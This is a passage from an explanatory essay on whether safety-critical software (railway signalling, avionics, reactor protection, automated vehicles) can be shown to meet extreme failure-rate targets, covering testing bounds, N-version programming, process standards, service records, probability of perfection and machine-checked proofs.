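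Different programmers making similar mistakes is part of the explanation. Littlewood and Strigini give another, which applies even if the teams never influence each other: some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. But both programs receive the same hard inputs, so they fail together on a tenth of a tenth of those, which is 1 input in 10,000, or a hundred times as often.

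Several versions can still be better than one. According to Daniels and Tudor, Hatton used the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment to calculate that a vote among three versions would fail five to nine times less often, on average, than a single version. If three versions with the average failure rate had failed independently, the vote would have failed nearly 500 times less often. A five- to nine-fold improvement may be worth the money, but it is far too small to get from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in a billion hours.

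The experiment drew much criticism. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. In a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, Knight and Leveson wrote that claims that the technique achieves ultra-high reliability were "unproven hypotheses" until controlled experiments supported them, and that depending on such claims where lives were at risk raised ethical questions.

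Butler and Finelli doubted that any experiment could provide that support. Researchers can study joint failures only if they see some, which means using fairly unreliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and the researchers might conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. An experiment can show that versions aren't independent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it can't show that very reliable versions are independent.

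Cost used to be the other objection, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. Larger experiments like Knight and Leveson's are now affordable. But lower cost doesn't make the hard inputs any easier, and versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than versions from separate teams.

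### Simulated hours

Butler and Finelli expected testers to have few copies of a system, and expected a real-time program to use most of its computer's capacity, so tests couldn't run much faster than real time. Cheap computing weakens both assumptions. If a team can run 10,000 simulations at once, each 1,000 times faster than real time, it collects 10 million hours of operation every hour. The 3 billion hours needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence then take less than two weeks. A software change is also much less of a setback, since the team can repeat the whole test on the new version.

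The difficulty is then in building a simulator that produces the right inputs with the right frequencies. Suppose that once in a million hours, real aircraft meet a combination of ice, turbulence and a faulty sensor that the simulator never generates. The simulated hours give no evidence of how the program would handle that combination. A cautious analyst has to assume that it would fail, so the upper limit on its failure rate can't go below one in a million hours, however long the simulation runs.

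To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, the team would need to know that such omissions matter less than once in a billion hours. By the failure-free bound, showing this from observation alone takes 3 billion hours of real-world records that contain nothing the simulator can't reproduce. Records are easier to collect than test hours because they can come from aircraft running other software, and they remain useful after the program changes. But they are less informative where the program's actions affect what happens next, since a new program may steer the aircraft into situations the old one avoided.

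## Does following the required process deliver the failure rate?

Neither testing nor simulation can show that software meets the strictest targets, so the case for a SIL 4 or level A program depends mainly on how its developers worked. People may use the levels to infer a failure rate from that work. By this reasoning, software developed with everything IEC recommends for SIL 4 should fail dangerously about as rarely as SIL 4 allows, and software developed to SIL 2 should fail about a hundred times as often. The inference is partly reasonable, because extra reviews and tests usually find more mistakes. But nobody derived the target rates from the recommended practices, so the real failure rates could be much better or much worse.

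Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call the step from process to failure rate a "large inductive gap". Suppose the developers of the chemical tank's vent program used every technique in the SIL 3 column. An assessor can confirm from the minutes and logs that they held the reviews and ran the tests, but still doesn't know whether anyone considered the sudden jump in pressure that keeps the vent shut. Habli and colleagues add that a target rate concerns chance in the world, while compliance gives an assessor confidence. Somebody has to argue that this much confidence is enough for that rate, and the standards don't.

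*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes a similar puzzle in DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation standard. Its objectives all concern the correctness of the code, and the stricter levels just have more of them. This leaves open why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour, a question Rushby thought had received little attention. Service records offer a way to check whether it does, even without an explanation.

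### 710 million hours of railway signalling

In 2019 Short tried to find out whether SIL 4 signalling fails as rarely as the people who wrote the railway standards had expected. Short collected deployment figures for five products. Four are interlockings, which stop signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. The fifth is the cab equipment of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), Europe's common train-control system.

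| Equipment | Number in use | Basis for the hours | Million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERTMS cab units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | A third of the gross total, since trains don't run all day and the figures include vehicles still on order | 300 |
| SSI interlockings | About 750 by 2007 | Steady growth from 1985 | 150 |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014 | Steady growth over 20 years | 150 |
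| LockTrac L90 interlockings | About 400 by 2014, guessed from 20,000 signals | Steady growth over 25 years | 60 |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | Steady growth from 1989 | 50 |

Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of such equipment. Since zero accidents would imply a rate of zero, Short assumed there had been one. One accident in 710 million hours is 1.4 per billion hours.

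However, a SIL limits unsafe failures, and most of those don't end in an accident. To estimate how many unsafe failures there are per accident, Short used data on trains that pass red signals. Between 1992 and 2001, British trains passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year. Four accidents resulted over the whole period, or about one for every 500 signals passed. Short allowed for 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident and rounded the accident rate to one per billion hours. This gave one unsafe failure in every 1 to 10 million hours, which is the SIL 2 band.

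The figure is an upper limit, and the true failure rate could be far below it, so it doesn't show that SIL 4 signalling performs like SIL 2 equipment. The limit also holds with only 63% confidence, because it was calculated by counting zero accidents as one. For 95% confidence, zero accidents must be counted as three, which raises the limit to between one failure in 2.4 million hours and one in 240,000, partly in the SIL 1 band.

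The ratio of failures to accidents is a guess based on an analogy with trains passing red signals, and four accidents are too few to estimate it precisely. The analogy could also bias the estimate in either direction. False greens may cause accidents more often, because a driver who passes a red signal may notice and brake, while one who sees a false green has no reason to. But they may also cause accidents less often, because a signal can show a false green when no train is near, whereas passing a red signal always involves a train.

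Counting unsafe failures would make the ratio unnecessary. At exactly the SIL 4 limit, 710 million hours would produce about 7 unsafe failures, while Short's assumed accident implies about 500. Short knew first-hand of three, one of them during testing before the system entered service. Suppliers and railways keep failure records that could show whether the true number is closer to 7 or to 500, but they don't publish them. The records are probably also incomplete, because a false green on an empty line may go unnoticed. The European Union Agency for Railways reports just under 500 unsafe signalling failures a year for 2011 to 2015, but doesn't separate electronic equipment from the rest.

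Short also speculated about equipment the count had missed. If the true number of interlocking hours is twice as high, and each interlocking has 25 remote trackside units and 25 axle counters, which detect trains by counting wheels, the total is about 42 billion hours. At that total, 500 failures come to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. But Short had counted less than 2% of those hours, and the estimate now also assumes that the added equipment had no accidents.

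If a safe route depends on an interlocking and several remote units, a dangerous failure of any of them counts against the SIL of the whole function. Counting the remote units separately lowers the failure rate per box without making the route any safer. Counting axle counters separately is fairer, because detecting a train is a safety function of its own. If the box count excluded both remote units and axle counters, the same 500 failures would come to about one per 2 million hours.

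Even a perfect count wouldn't show what effect the standards had. Some of these interlockings are older than the European standards. Short reasonably includes them because the standards mostly codified what good signalling engineers were already doing, but that makes the hours evidence for those engineers' practice rather than for the SIL 4 tables. Short also counted only SIL 4 equipment, so the data can't show whether SIL 2 work would have done worse.

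### Thirty years of airliners

Aviation has more operating hours and better accident reports. In *Avionics software problem occurrence rates*, Shooman (1996) used US federal aviation databases to estimate how often airborne software fails. Habli and colleagues and Short both report that the data suggested fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. This upper figure is a hundred times aviation's 10⁻⁹ target, but a thousand times lower than 10⁻⁴ per hour, which Habli and colleagues say is generally the best rate that testing can demonstrate before release. Developers may well achieve lower failure rates than they can demonstrate in advance. Short found few other studies of this kind.

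The best-known claim about the record is Daniels's from 2011, that investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. Daniels and Tudor repeated it in 2022, when about 27,000 commercial jets were in service.

This is a strong result. Suppose airliners have flown a billion hours with such software, a modest guess for a fleet of that size. The failure-free bound then gives 95% confidence that software that violates its requirements destroys fewer than three aircraft per billion hours, counting all the programs on board together.

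But the claim leaves out failures that the crew survived. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes two from 2005. On an Airbus A340 bound for London, faulty logic kept a failing fuel computer in control although a working backup was available. One engine lost power and a second began to fluctuate before the pilot landed in Amsterdam. On a Boeing 777 out of Perth, a software flaw let a unit use an accelerometer that it had already recorded as broken. The pilot saw warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. As with the railways, lost aircraft are a small and uncertain fraction of dangerous failures.

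Manufacturers also correct their software after delivery. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they monitor it through occurrence reports and fleet trends, and any update goes through the standard certification process. So part of the good record comes from programs that engineers improved in service.

Rushby thinks DO-178B probably works, but lists other possible reasons for airliners' safety record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons go into the next rules. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. Few companies build their systems, most of those have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. Since all these conditions held at once, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

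### Correct programs, wrong requirements

Daniels and Tudor name four accidents in which software did what its requirements specified and contributed to a crash:

- In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the runway in Warsaw. The software was to deploy the ground spoilers and thrust reversers only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight, and this delayed them.
- In 2007 another A320 overran in São Paulo. One reverser was out of order, and the pilot pulled back only the other engine's lever. The requirements allowed neither reverser to deploy unless both levers were at idle or reverse.
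- In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an angle-of-attack sensor failed. The requirements for the MCAS flight-control software led it to apply full nose-down trim.

*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives an admittedly simplified account of Warsaw, in which the software required the wheels to be turning before allowing reverse thrust, but the aircraft was aquaplaning. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, points out that the engineers had recognized the hazard of reverse thrust in flight. The requirement that protected against it made the landing more dangerous. Checking the code against its specification would not settle whether a pilot should be able to override the software in such a case, because that decision concerns the whole aircraft.

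These accidents don't refute the claim about DO-178B, which assigns most of the work on system requirements to other engineers. They still matter for the failure rate, because mistakes in specifications also cause systematic failures. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 airliners would have one such crash in about 300 years, but the two 737 MAX crashes happened within five months.

Heimdahl and colleagues cite a 2013 talk in which Rushby traced every reported software incident in commercial avionics to incorrect requirements for components. If that is right, moving a program from level B to level A mostly adds work that would prevent few further failures.

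### Evidence on single levels and techniques

An experiment could in principle isolate the effect of a level if teams built the same flight control program to levels A, B and C, and airlines flew all three versions for years. Nobody will do this, so researchers have to look for other evidence.

The National Research Council reports a 2001 study by German and Mooney, who analysed the code of systems certified to levels A and B and found no discernible difference between the levels in the remaining anomalies, many of which were serious and related to safety. This is the most direct evidence against inferring a failure rate from a level, but a count of anomalies isn't a failure rate, and comparing neighbouring levels can't show whether level A software is better than level D software. McDermid, whom Habli and colleagues quote, concluded that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that stricter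 levels give lower failure rates, but accepted that this assessment wasn't conclusive.

The National Research Council considered modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the condition-by-condition testing that level A adds, to be the main difference between the two levels. It inferred that MC/DC, at least as these developers applied it, does little to expose the serious defects that remain. Level A also requires more independent checking, so if German and Mooney's result is evidence that MC/DC does little, it is also evidence that the extra checking does little.

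In a survey that the National Research Council cites, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC rarely revealed errors and 12% said that it never did. Three quarters found its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive. Jackson also calls it extremely costly and says studies haven't substantiated its benefits.

However, counting the errors that the tests reveal may undervalue MC/DC. Rushby points out that developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. They can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, and any code that no requirement calls for will show up as untested. A team's MC/DC tests could therefore reveal no errors because the team, knowing it would have to run them, wrote better requirements.

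That benefit disappears if a team uses a tool to generate tests from the code just to satisfy the criterion. Slides by Heimdahl (2011) show the intended order, in which testers start from the requirements, measure coverage and use the gaps to guide further tests. Heimdahl and colleagues also warn that contractors can structure their code to make MC/DC easier to satisfy. They doubt that MC/DC is worth its cost, but would keep it until somebody develops a better method.

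Studies of other techniques tend to measure something other than failure rates. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial in which engineers looked for 48 errors planted in car software. Manual review, a commercial checking tool and a tool based on mathematical proof each found all 48. The proof tool, made by Tudor's company, also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and cut the time by 60–80%. These are good reasons to buy the tool, but because every method found every planted error, the trial could hardly show which one would leave fewer errors in a real program.

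Computer security allows a better test, because attackers find weaknesses often enough for researchers to count them. Microsoft had evaluators certify Windows 2000 under the Common Criteria, an international security standard with seven levels. According to the National Research Council, this cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the release. Windows Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities before it was evaluated, thanks to practical measures such as automatic code analysis. A member of the Council's committee had taken part in this work at Microsoft. The result doesn't carry over directly to aviation, where reviewers follow a project throughout, because Common Criteria evaluators at the usual levels rely heavily on documents. But it shows that a demanding, graded and expensive process can fail to improve the outcome customers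 care about.

In 2007, the National Research Council concluded that there is "no established universal correlation between process and dependability". It still considered a rigorous process essential, because nobody can trust test results from a team that loses track of which version it tested. Heimdahl and colleagues criticized the study as vague and too narrowly focused on testing and mathematical proof. They found that the aviation software standard DO-178B had served well, and saw no evidence that it needed radical change. The two positions are compatible, because a process can work well as a whole even if nobody knows which parts of it are necessary.

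### Service history as evidence for certification

If a process can't guarantee a failure rate, a program's service record might be better evidence. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime tried to work out when an authority should accept that record in place of some of the work that DO-178C requires, in their study for the FAA, *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (2016).

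The study's first method is a series of questions about whether the program will receive the same inputs as in its earlier service, over the same ranges and at the same rates, whether it will run in the same operating modes, and whether users reported problems in enough detail. Most paths through the questions end with discarding the service record. At the time, projects were using service experience only for level D hardware, not for software, so the study contains no real software service data.

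Airlines collect data mainly for maintenance, often in monthly batches that don't give the exact time of a failure, and the industry has no agreed way to classify faults. Mutuel and colleagues therefore advise makers to build failure recording into a product from the start. A program's failure record also becomes weaker evidence when the program changes. The National Research Council cites a study of medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, in which 192 of the 242 software recalls came from defects that programmers introduced during maintenance.

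The second method, which the industry hadn't adopted, sets a minimum period of service for each level, alongside a description of the system:

| Level | Minimum service, in flight hours |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 |
| B | 10,000 |
| C | 100 |
| D | 1 |

A million hours without a failure supports, with 95% confidence, a claim of about one failure in 330,000 hours, which is 3,000 times too weak for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The minimum is so low because Mutuel and colleagues divide the target by the part's contribution to the aircraft's failure condition, and their figures fit a contribution of one thousandth. They admit that a maker may find any such fraction hard to justify. They also assume, "in the absence of relevant statistics", that design faults occur as often as random ones, the same assumption Short had tried to check on the railways.

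### A good fleet and a new program

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508 couldn't agree on what a SIL process lets them claim. They attributed this to industry having spent 20 years building critical software without documenting how well its methods worked. Engineers had become much better at proving properties of programs, for example, but nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that stricter practices for more critical software were a reasonable way to aim for good results, but they said there was little hard evidence of how much those practices improve the chances of success.

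Daniels and Tudor reply that there are now nearly 30 years of such evidence, and that meeting DO-178B's objectives "has been sufficient" for the software side of certification. Their reply has some force, because airliners have since had the extensive operational use that Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 would be needed to know whether a system had reached an extreme target. An authority that approves another conventional airliner from an experienced maker under the same rules has good reason to expect similar software.

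But new aircraft software has none of the flight hours that existing software has accumulated. The existing record supports it only to the extent that the two are similar, and the 737 MAX shows that even an experienced maker can add one function with disastrous requirements. The aviation record is even weaker evidence for a SIL 3 controller from a small chemical-industry supplier that follows different tables without aviation's investigators or close oversight. Rushby doubts that a single standard would suit medical devices as well as it suits aircraft, because the devices vary much more. Jackson cites a case in Panama in 2001, when poorly engineered software in a certified radiotherapy machine led to fatal overdoses.

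## Can evidence of good development be turned into a number?

An engineer who reviews the chemical tank's vent program line by line and finds no mistake still can't say whether it fails once in 10,000 overpressures or once in a million. But she has some reason to believe that it contains no dangerous mistake, and some researchers argue that the number should express how strong that belief is. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that recommended practices are evidence "for probability of perfection", not for any particular failure rate above zero.

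The probability of perfection is the probability, given the evidence, that a program contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. The vent program could misspell the messages on its display and still be perfect, as long as the vent always opens. But perfection is stricter than correctness in another respect. Rushby (2009) points out in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that people judge correctness against written requirements, while a perfect program also needs the requirements to be right. For example, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX was not perfect, even though it met its requirements.

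People who approve life-critical software may already see an extra check as raising the chance that no dangerous defect is left, rather than as lowering an upper limit on the software's failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) reported this from their own limited experience in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*.

### A limit that doesn't depend on time

A perfect program never fails, so all the risk comes from the chance that the program is imperfect:

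chance of ever failing = chance of imperfection × chance of ever failing if imperfect

The last factor can't exceed 1. An assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect can therefore put the chance that it ever fails at no more than 10%, whether it runs for a day or a century. An assessor who knows only a failure rate has no such limit, because the chance of at least one failure approaches certainty as the running time grows. Bertolino and Strigini calculate the chance of a failure-free lifetime for three imaginary systems, where a run is one demand on the reactor, one flight or one car trip:

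| System | Runs in its lifetime | Failure probability 10⁻³ per run | 10⁻⁷ per run | 10⁻⁹ per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of one reactor, 30 years | 60 | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | About 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | About 0 | About 0 | 5% |

A 90% probability of perfection guarantees at least a 90% probability of no failures in every row. This adds little for the reactor, because testers can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻³ directly, but for the cars it guarantees a higher probability of no failures than a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per trip would.

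Rushby applies the idea to his puzzle about aviation levels. DO-178B had 57 objectives at level C and 65 at level B, and nobody could explain how eight more objectives would cut the failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the objectives are evidence of perfection, no such explanation is needed, because level B work only has to make perfection more likely than level C work does.

An assessor also needs to know how likely the program could be to fail if it is imperfect. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine aircraft software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic fault. In their view, this alone would satisfy the rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected during the whole life of an aircraft type. But in the other 10% of cases the software might fail on one flight in 100, and they doubt that anyone would accept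 that. About 300 realistic test flights without a failure would make such a high rate implausible. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples of very bad software in carefully built systems. The first software delivered for the Space Shuttle had a more than 1% chance of a synchronization error each time it started. The Ariane 5 guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

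### One complex channel and one simple one

The Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it perfect. The hard-wired secondary system is much simpler, and its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to combine a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for a complex channel, A, with a probability of perfection for a simple channel, B.

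If B is perfect, the whole system can't fail, whatever A does. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails on every demand on which A fails. The system therefore fails, at most, when A fails and B is imperfect. Once the assessor knows both probabilities, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand, so the two can be multiplied:

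system pfd ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect

If A has a pfd of 0.0001 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. Testing the whole system to that level would take 3 million failure-free demands at 95% confidence, while testing A alone to 0.0001 would take 30,000.

The same multiplication is wrong for two ordinary programs, because both are more likely to fail on hard inputs. Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on the input, since a hard input can only trigger a fault that B already has. Hard inputs may still make an imperfect B fail when A does, but the calculation already assumes that this always happens.

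Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* applies the theorem to programs that must finish on time. Channel A has all the features, and engineers measure how long it takes to run. Channel B has a simpler design that performs only the critical tasks, and engineers calculate the longest time it could need. If A misses a deadline once in 1,000 hours and there is a 1% chance that the analysis of B is wrong, both channels miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours.

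The result is an average over what the assessor doesn't know. In the reactor example, the system's pfd is 0 if B is perfect and may be as high as 0.0001 if B is imperfect.

The theorem also takes the two probabilities as known, which they never are. An assessor who sees A fail in a test may start to wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and whether B's developers made the same mistake. Her beliefs about the two channels are then no longer independent. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability, C, that some common cause defeats both channels:

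system pfd ≤ C + pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect

In Littlewood and Rushby's own example, A has a pfd of 0.001, B has a 0.01 chance of imperfection and C is 0.00001. The system's pfd is then about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. The same C would raise the one in a million above to 11 in a million. Littlewood and Rushby took C from the British nuclear limit on claims about common causes, so most of the 11 in a million comes from a regulator's judgement. They accept that this may be a reason to doubt all claims of extreme reliability, though it may also mean that their treatment of common causes is too crude.

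Littlewood and Povyakalo offer an alternative, with the motto "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This avoids the need for C, but it leaves a 15% doubt and sets no limit on how bad the system might be if that doubt is justified.

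### Letting the mathematics choose the worst case

Failure-free use should make an assessor more confident that a program is perfect. Calculating how much more with ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, a statement of how likely the assessor thought each possible pfd was before seeing the record. Few people can supply one. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes an exercise in which twelve experts judged the same system, then revised their estimates after hearing one another's views. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine spanned two or three orders of magnitude. Strigini and Povyakalo aren't surprised by that sort of result, because experts on critical software almost never find out whether they were right. The people known to be good at judging probabilities are weather forecasters and bookmakers,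 who find out within days.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only one or two beliefs, such as a 50% probability that the software is perfect. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic prediction given the observed record.

Strigini and Povyakalo illustrate this with a safety-critical system in a new car model. The assessor thought it 50% likely to be perfect, and the fleet has now driven for a year without a failure. How likely is a second failure-free year, if the fleet stays the same size? That depends on how a faulty system would behave. If it would almost certainly have failed in the first year, the clean record shows that the system is perfect. If it would hardly ever fail in a year, the second year is safe anyway. The worst case is somewhere in between. Writing x for the chance that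 a faulty system gets through one year:

chance of a failure-free second year = (0.5 + 0.5x²) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5x)

This is lowest, at 0.83, when x is about 0.41. The assessor can therefore claim at least an 83% chance of a clean second year without assuming anything about how often a faulty system fails. If she started from 90% instead of 50%, she could claim 97%.

The claim weakens as the assessor looks further ahead. The assessor who began 50% sure that the system was perfect can claim only about a 60% chance of no failure over the next ten years, and 50% over an unlimited future. The method works best when the record is long and the period to be predicted is short. If a protection system has passed 1,000 realistic tests and will face 100 demands in its life, even an assessor who began 50% sure can claim a 97% chance that it never fails.

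A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, so the argument no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a supposedly perfect system fails, engineers normally either withdraw it and fix it or show that the fault rarely matters, and in either case they need a new argument.

An assumption that looks cautious can easily make an assessor too confident. Suppose she assumes that if the program is faulty, every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Faulty programs then have an average pfd of 0.5. Programs that bad would fail almost immediately, so a handful of successes would make her nearly certain that the program is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo's worst case gives much lower predictions of reliability.

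Coarse records can mislead in a similar way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when to override a self-driving car. A log may show that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to use it conservatively.

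The hypothesis that software is perfect isn't always sensible. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops it for automated vehicles, whose safety software has already failed with fatal results. The assessor instead assumes that the failure rate per mile is at least some small positive number and asks whether the vehicle is safe enough.

### When the program changes

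Some confidence in a program can carry over when it is updated. If none did, a maker that updates its software every month would never collect much evidence. Suppose the car system in the example receives an update, and the assessor is 90% sure that the update adds no new fault. The old version had at least an 83% chance of a clean second year. Subtracting the 10% doubt about the update gives the new version at least a 73% chance.

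Salako and Muhammad summarize more refined methods. In one, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the old version's safe operation as evidence for the new version's safety when there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. Later work adds the assessor's prior confidence in perfection, which helps while the new version has little operating experience.

Bishop and colleagues propose "confidence bootstrapping" for automated vehicles. The maker starts with limited use, calculates a lower bound on the chance of completing the next stretch without a failure, and expands use as safe operation raises that bound. The bound is higher for shorter stretches. In the car example, the assessor who began at 50% can claim a bound of 83% for as much driving as the fleet has already done, and 97% for a tenth as much. But the first stretch has no operating record to support it, so the people on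 the road at that point depend entirely on the assessor's prior belief.

All of this requires an argument that the change did no harm. For conventional software, programmers can list the altered lines and analyse what depends on them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts this method for new versions in general but considers it probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Retraining may change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining.

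### Where would a 1% chance of imperfection come from?

The obvious source for such a number is the developer's track record. If a company has written many similar programs and nearly all of them proved to be perfect, the next one probably is too. But under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), an assessor who starts from ignorance needs 98 perfect programs in a row to reach a 1% chance of imperfection, and nearly 10,000 to reach 0.01%. Littlewood and Rushby consider chances of imperfection between 1% and 0.01% credible for a simple channel with a formal proof. No company has a record that long, so these values depend on how much the assessor trusts the analysis of the particular program. They acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, so they used the cautious end of the range.

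Nobody can be sure that the earlier programs were perfect either, because decades of failure-free service show only that a program's pfd is zero or very small. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this problem by replacing "perfect" with "so nearly perfect that a failure is very unlikely in the period considered", and the worst-case calculation still works. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, makes a similar change to the two-channel argument, where the simple channel need only be "quasi-perfect". *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating experience of earlier similar systems to support a claim about a new one. These methods can use an imperfect record, but only if someone has kept one.

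The evidence from aviation is mixed. Littlewood and Rushby think the service history of highly assured aircraft software supports very low probabilities of imperfection. They cite a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo showing that as failure-free operation accumulates, an observer should increasingly attribute it to perfection rather than to a tiny failure rate. But German and Mooney found anomalies in level A and B software. If any of those anomalies could ever have caused a catastrophe, the program that contained it was not perfect, however well it performed in service.

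Bertolino and Strigini were cautious for the same kind of reason. They thought the probability of perfection could plausibly exceed 90% for a few lines of thoroughly checked code that do little more than compare a sensor reading with a threshold. They thought even moderate trust in perfection was very hard to justify for anything much more complicated.

The theory is hard to check because critical software rarely fails. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain that nobody can judge a standard by counting the failures it prevents when almost none occur with or without it. They propose testing the theory by experiment instead.

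### What a proof proves

A mathematical proof covers every input, including those no tester thought of, which makes it seem the best evidence that a program is perfect. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections. First, the proof may contain a mistake, in which case the program's failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Second, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. They expected better tools to reduce the first problem but not to remove the second. They thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that "the set of these problems is now empty".

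The vent program's fault is a subtraction that overflows when the pressure jumps. If the engineers describe the program with ordinary integers, which have no upper limit, they can prove that the vent always opens, but on the real processor it will stay shut when the subtraction overflows. A contradiction in the description is even worse because, as Rushby notes, anything can be proved from it.

Rushby regards wrong requirements as the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but doesn't count them against the proof. He is writing about small monitoring programs, whose requirements come directly from the argument that the whole system is safe, so a mistake there would invalidate much more than the monitor. That is a fair way to divide the work, but wrong requirements can still cause failures, as they did on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, which Littlewood and Rushby describe.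 The designers of a monitor had assumed that any reading of more than 40 degrees of roll per second must come from a faulty data connection. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would have succeeded.

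Littlewood and Strigini's set is no longer empty, at least for narrowly defined properties. Researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs for CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, and for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A separate program verifies every step of such a proof, which answers most of the first objection. In 2011 Yang and colleagues spent about six processor-years testing CompCert with random programs. They found mistakes only outside the proved parts, whereas every other compiler they tested produced wrong results. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, which came from wrong assumptions about the specifications, the verification tools and the unproved code around the proved parts.

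Both results support a high probability that proved code matches its description, but they don't give the probability that a whole system is perfect. A handful of projects is too few to show whether the chance of imperfection is 1% or 0.01%. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and that is still largely true.

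The effort needed for proof has changed more. Machine-checked proofs of programs used to take specialists years. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues reported that general-purpose language models, given a formal specification, could write a program together with a proof that the checker accepted in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean. An assessor doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the proof, because the checker tests it in the same way as a human's. She does need to read the specification carefully, especially if a model wrote that too, because if it gives the wrong pressure for opening the vent, a program that opens the vent at that pressure can still be proved correct.

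Proofs that take less work to produce could also help supply the missing statistics. Researchers could have AI models write thousands of small control programs and prove them correct, then run the programs on realistic simulated plants and count how many fail despite their proofs. This would be a large version of the experiment that Rushby and colleagues proposed in 2014, and it would give assessors a measured starting point for estimating the chance that a program of that kind is imperfect.

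## How do the measured failure rates of AI compare with the targets?

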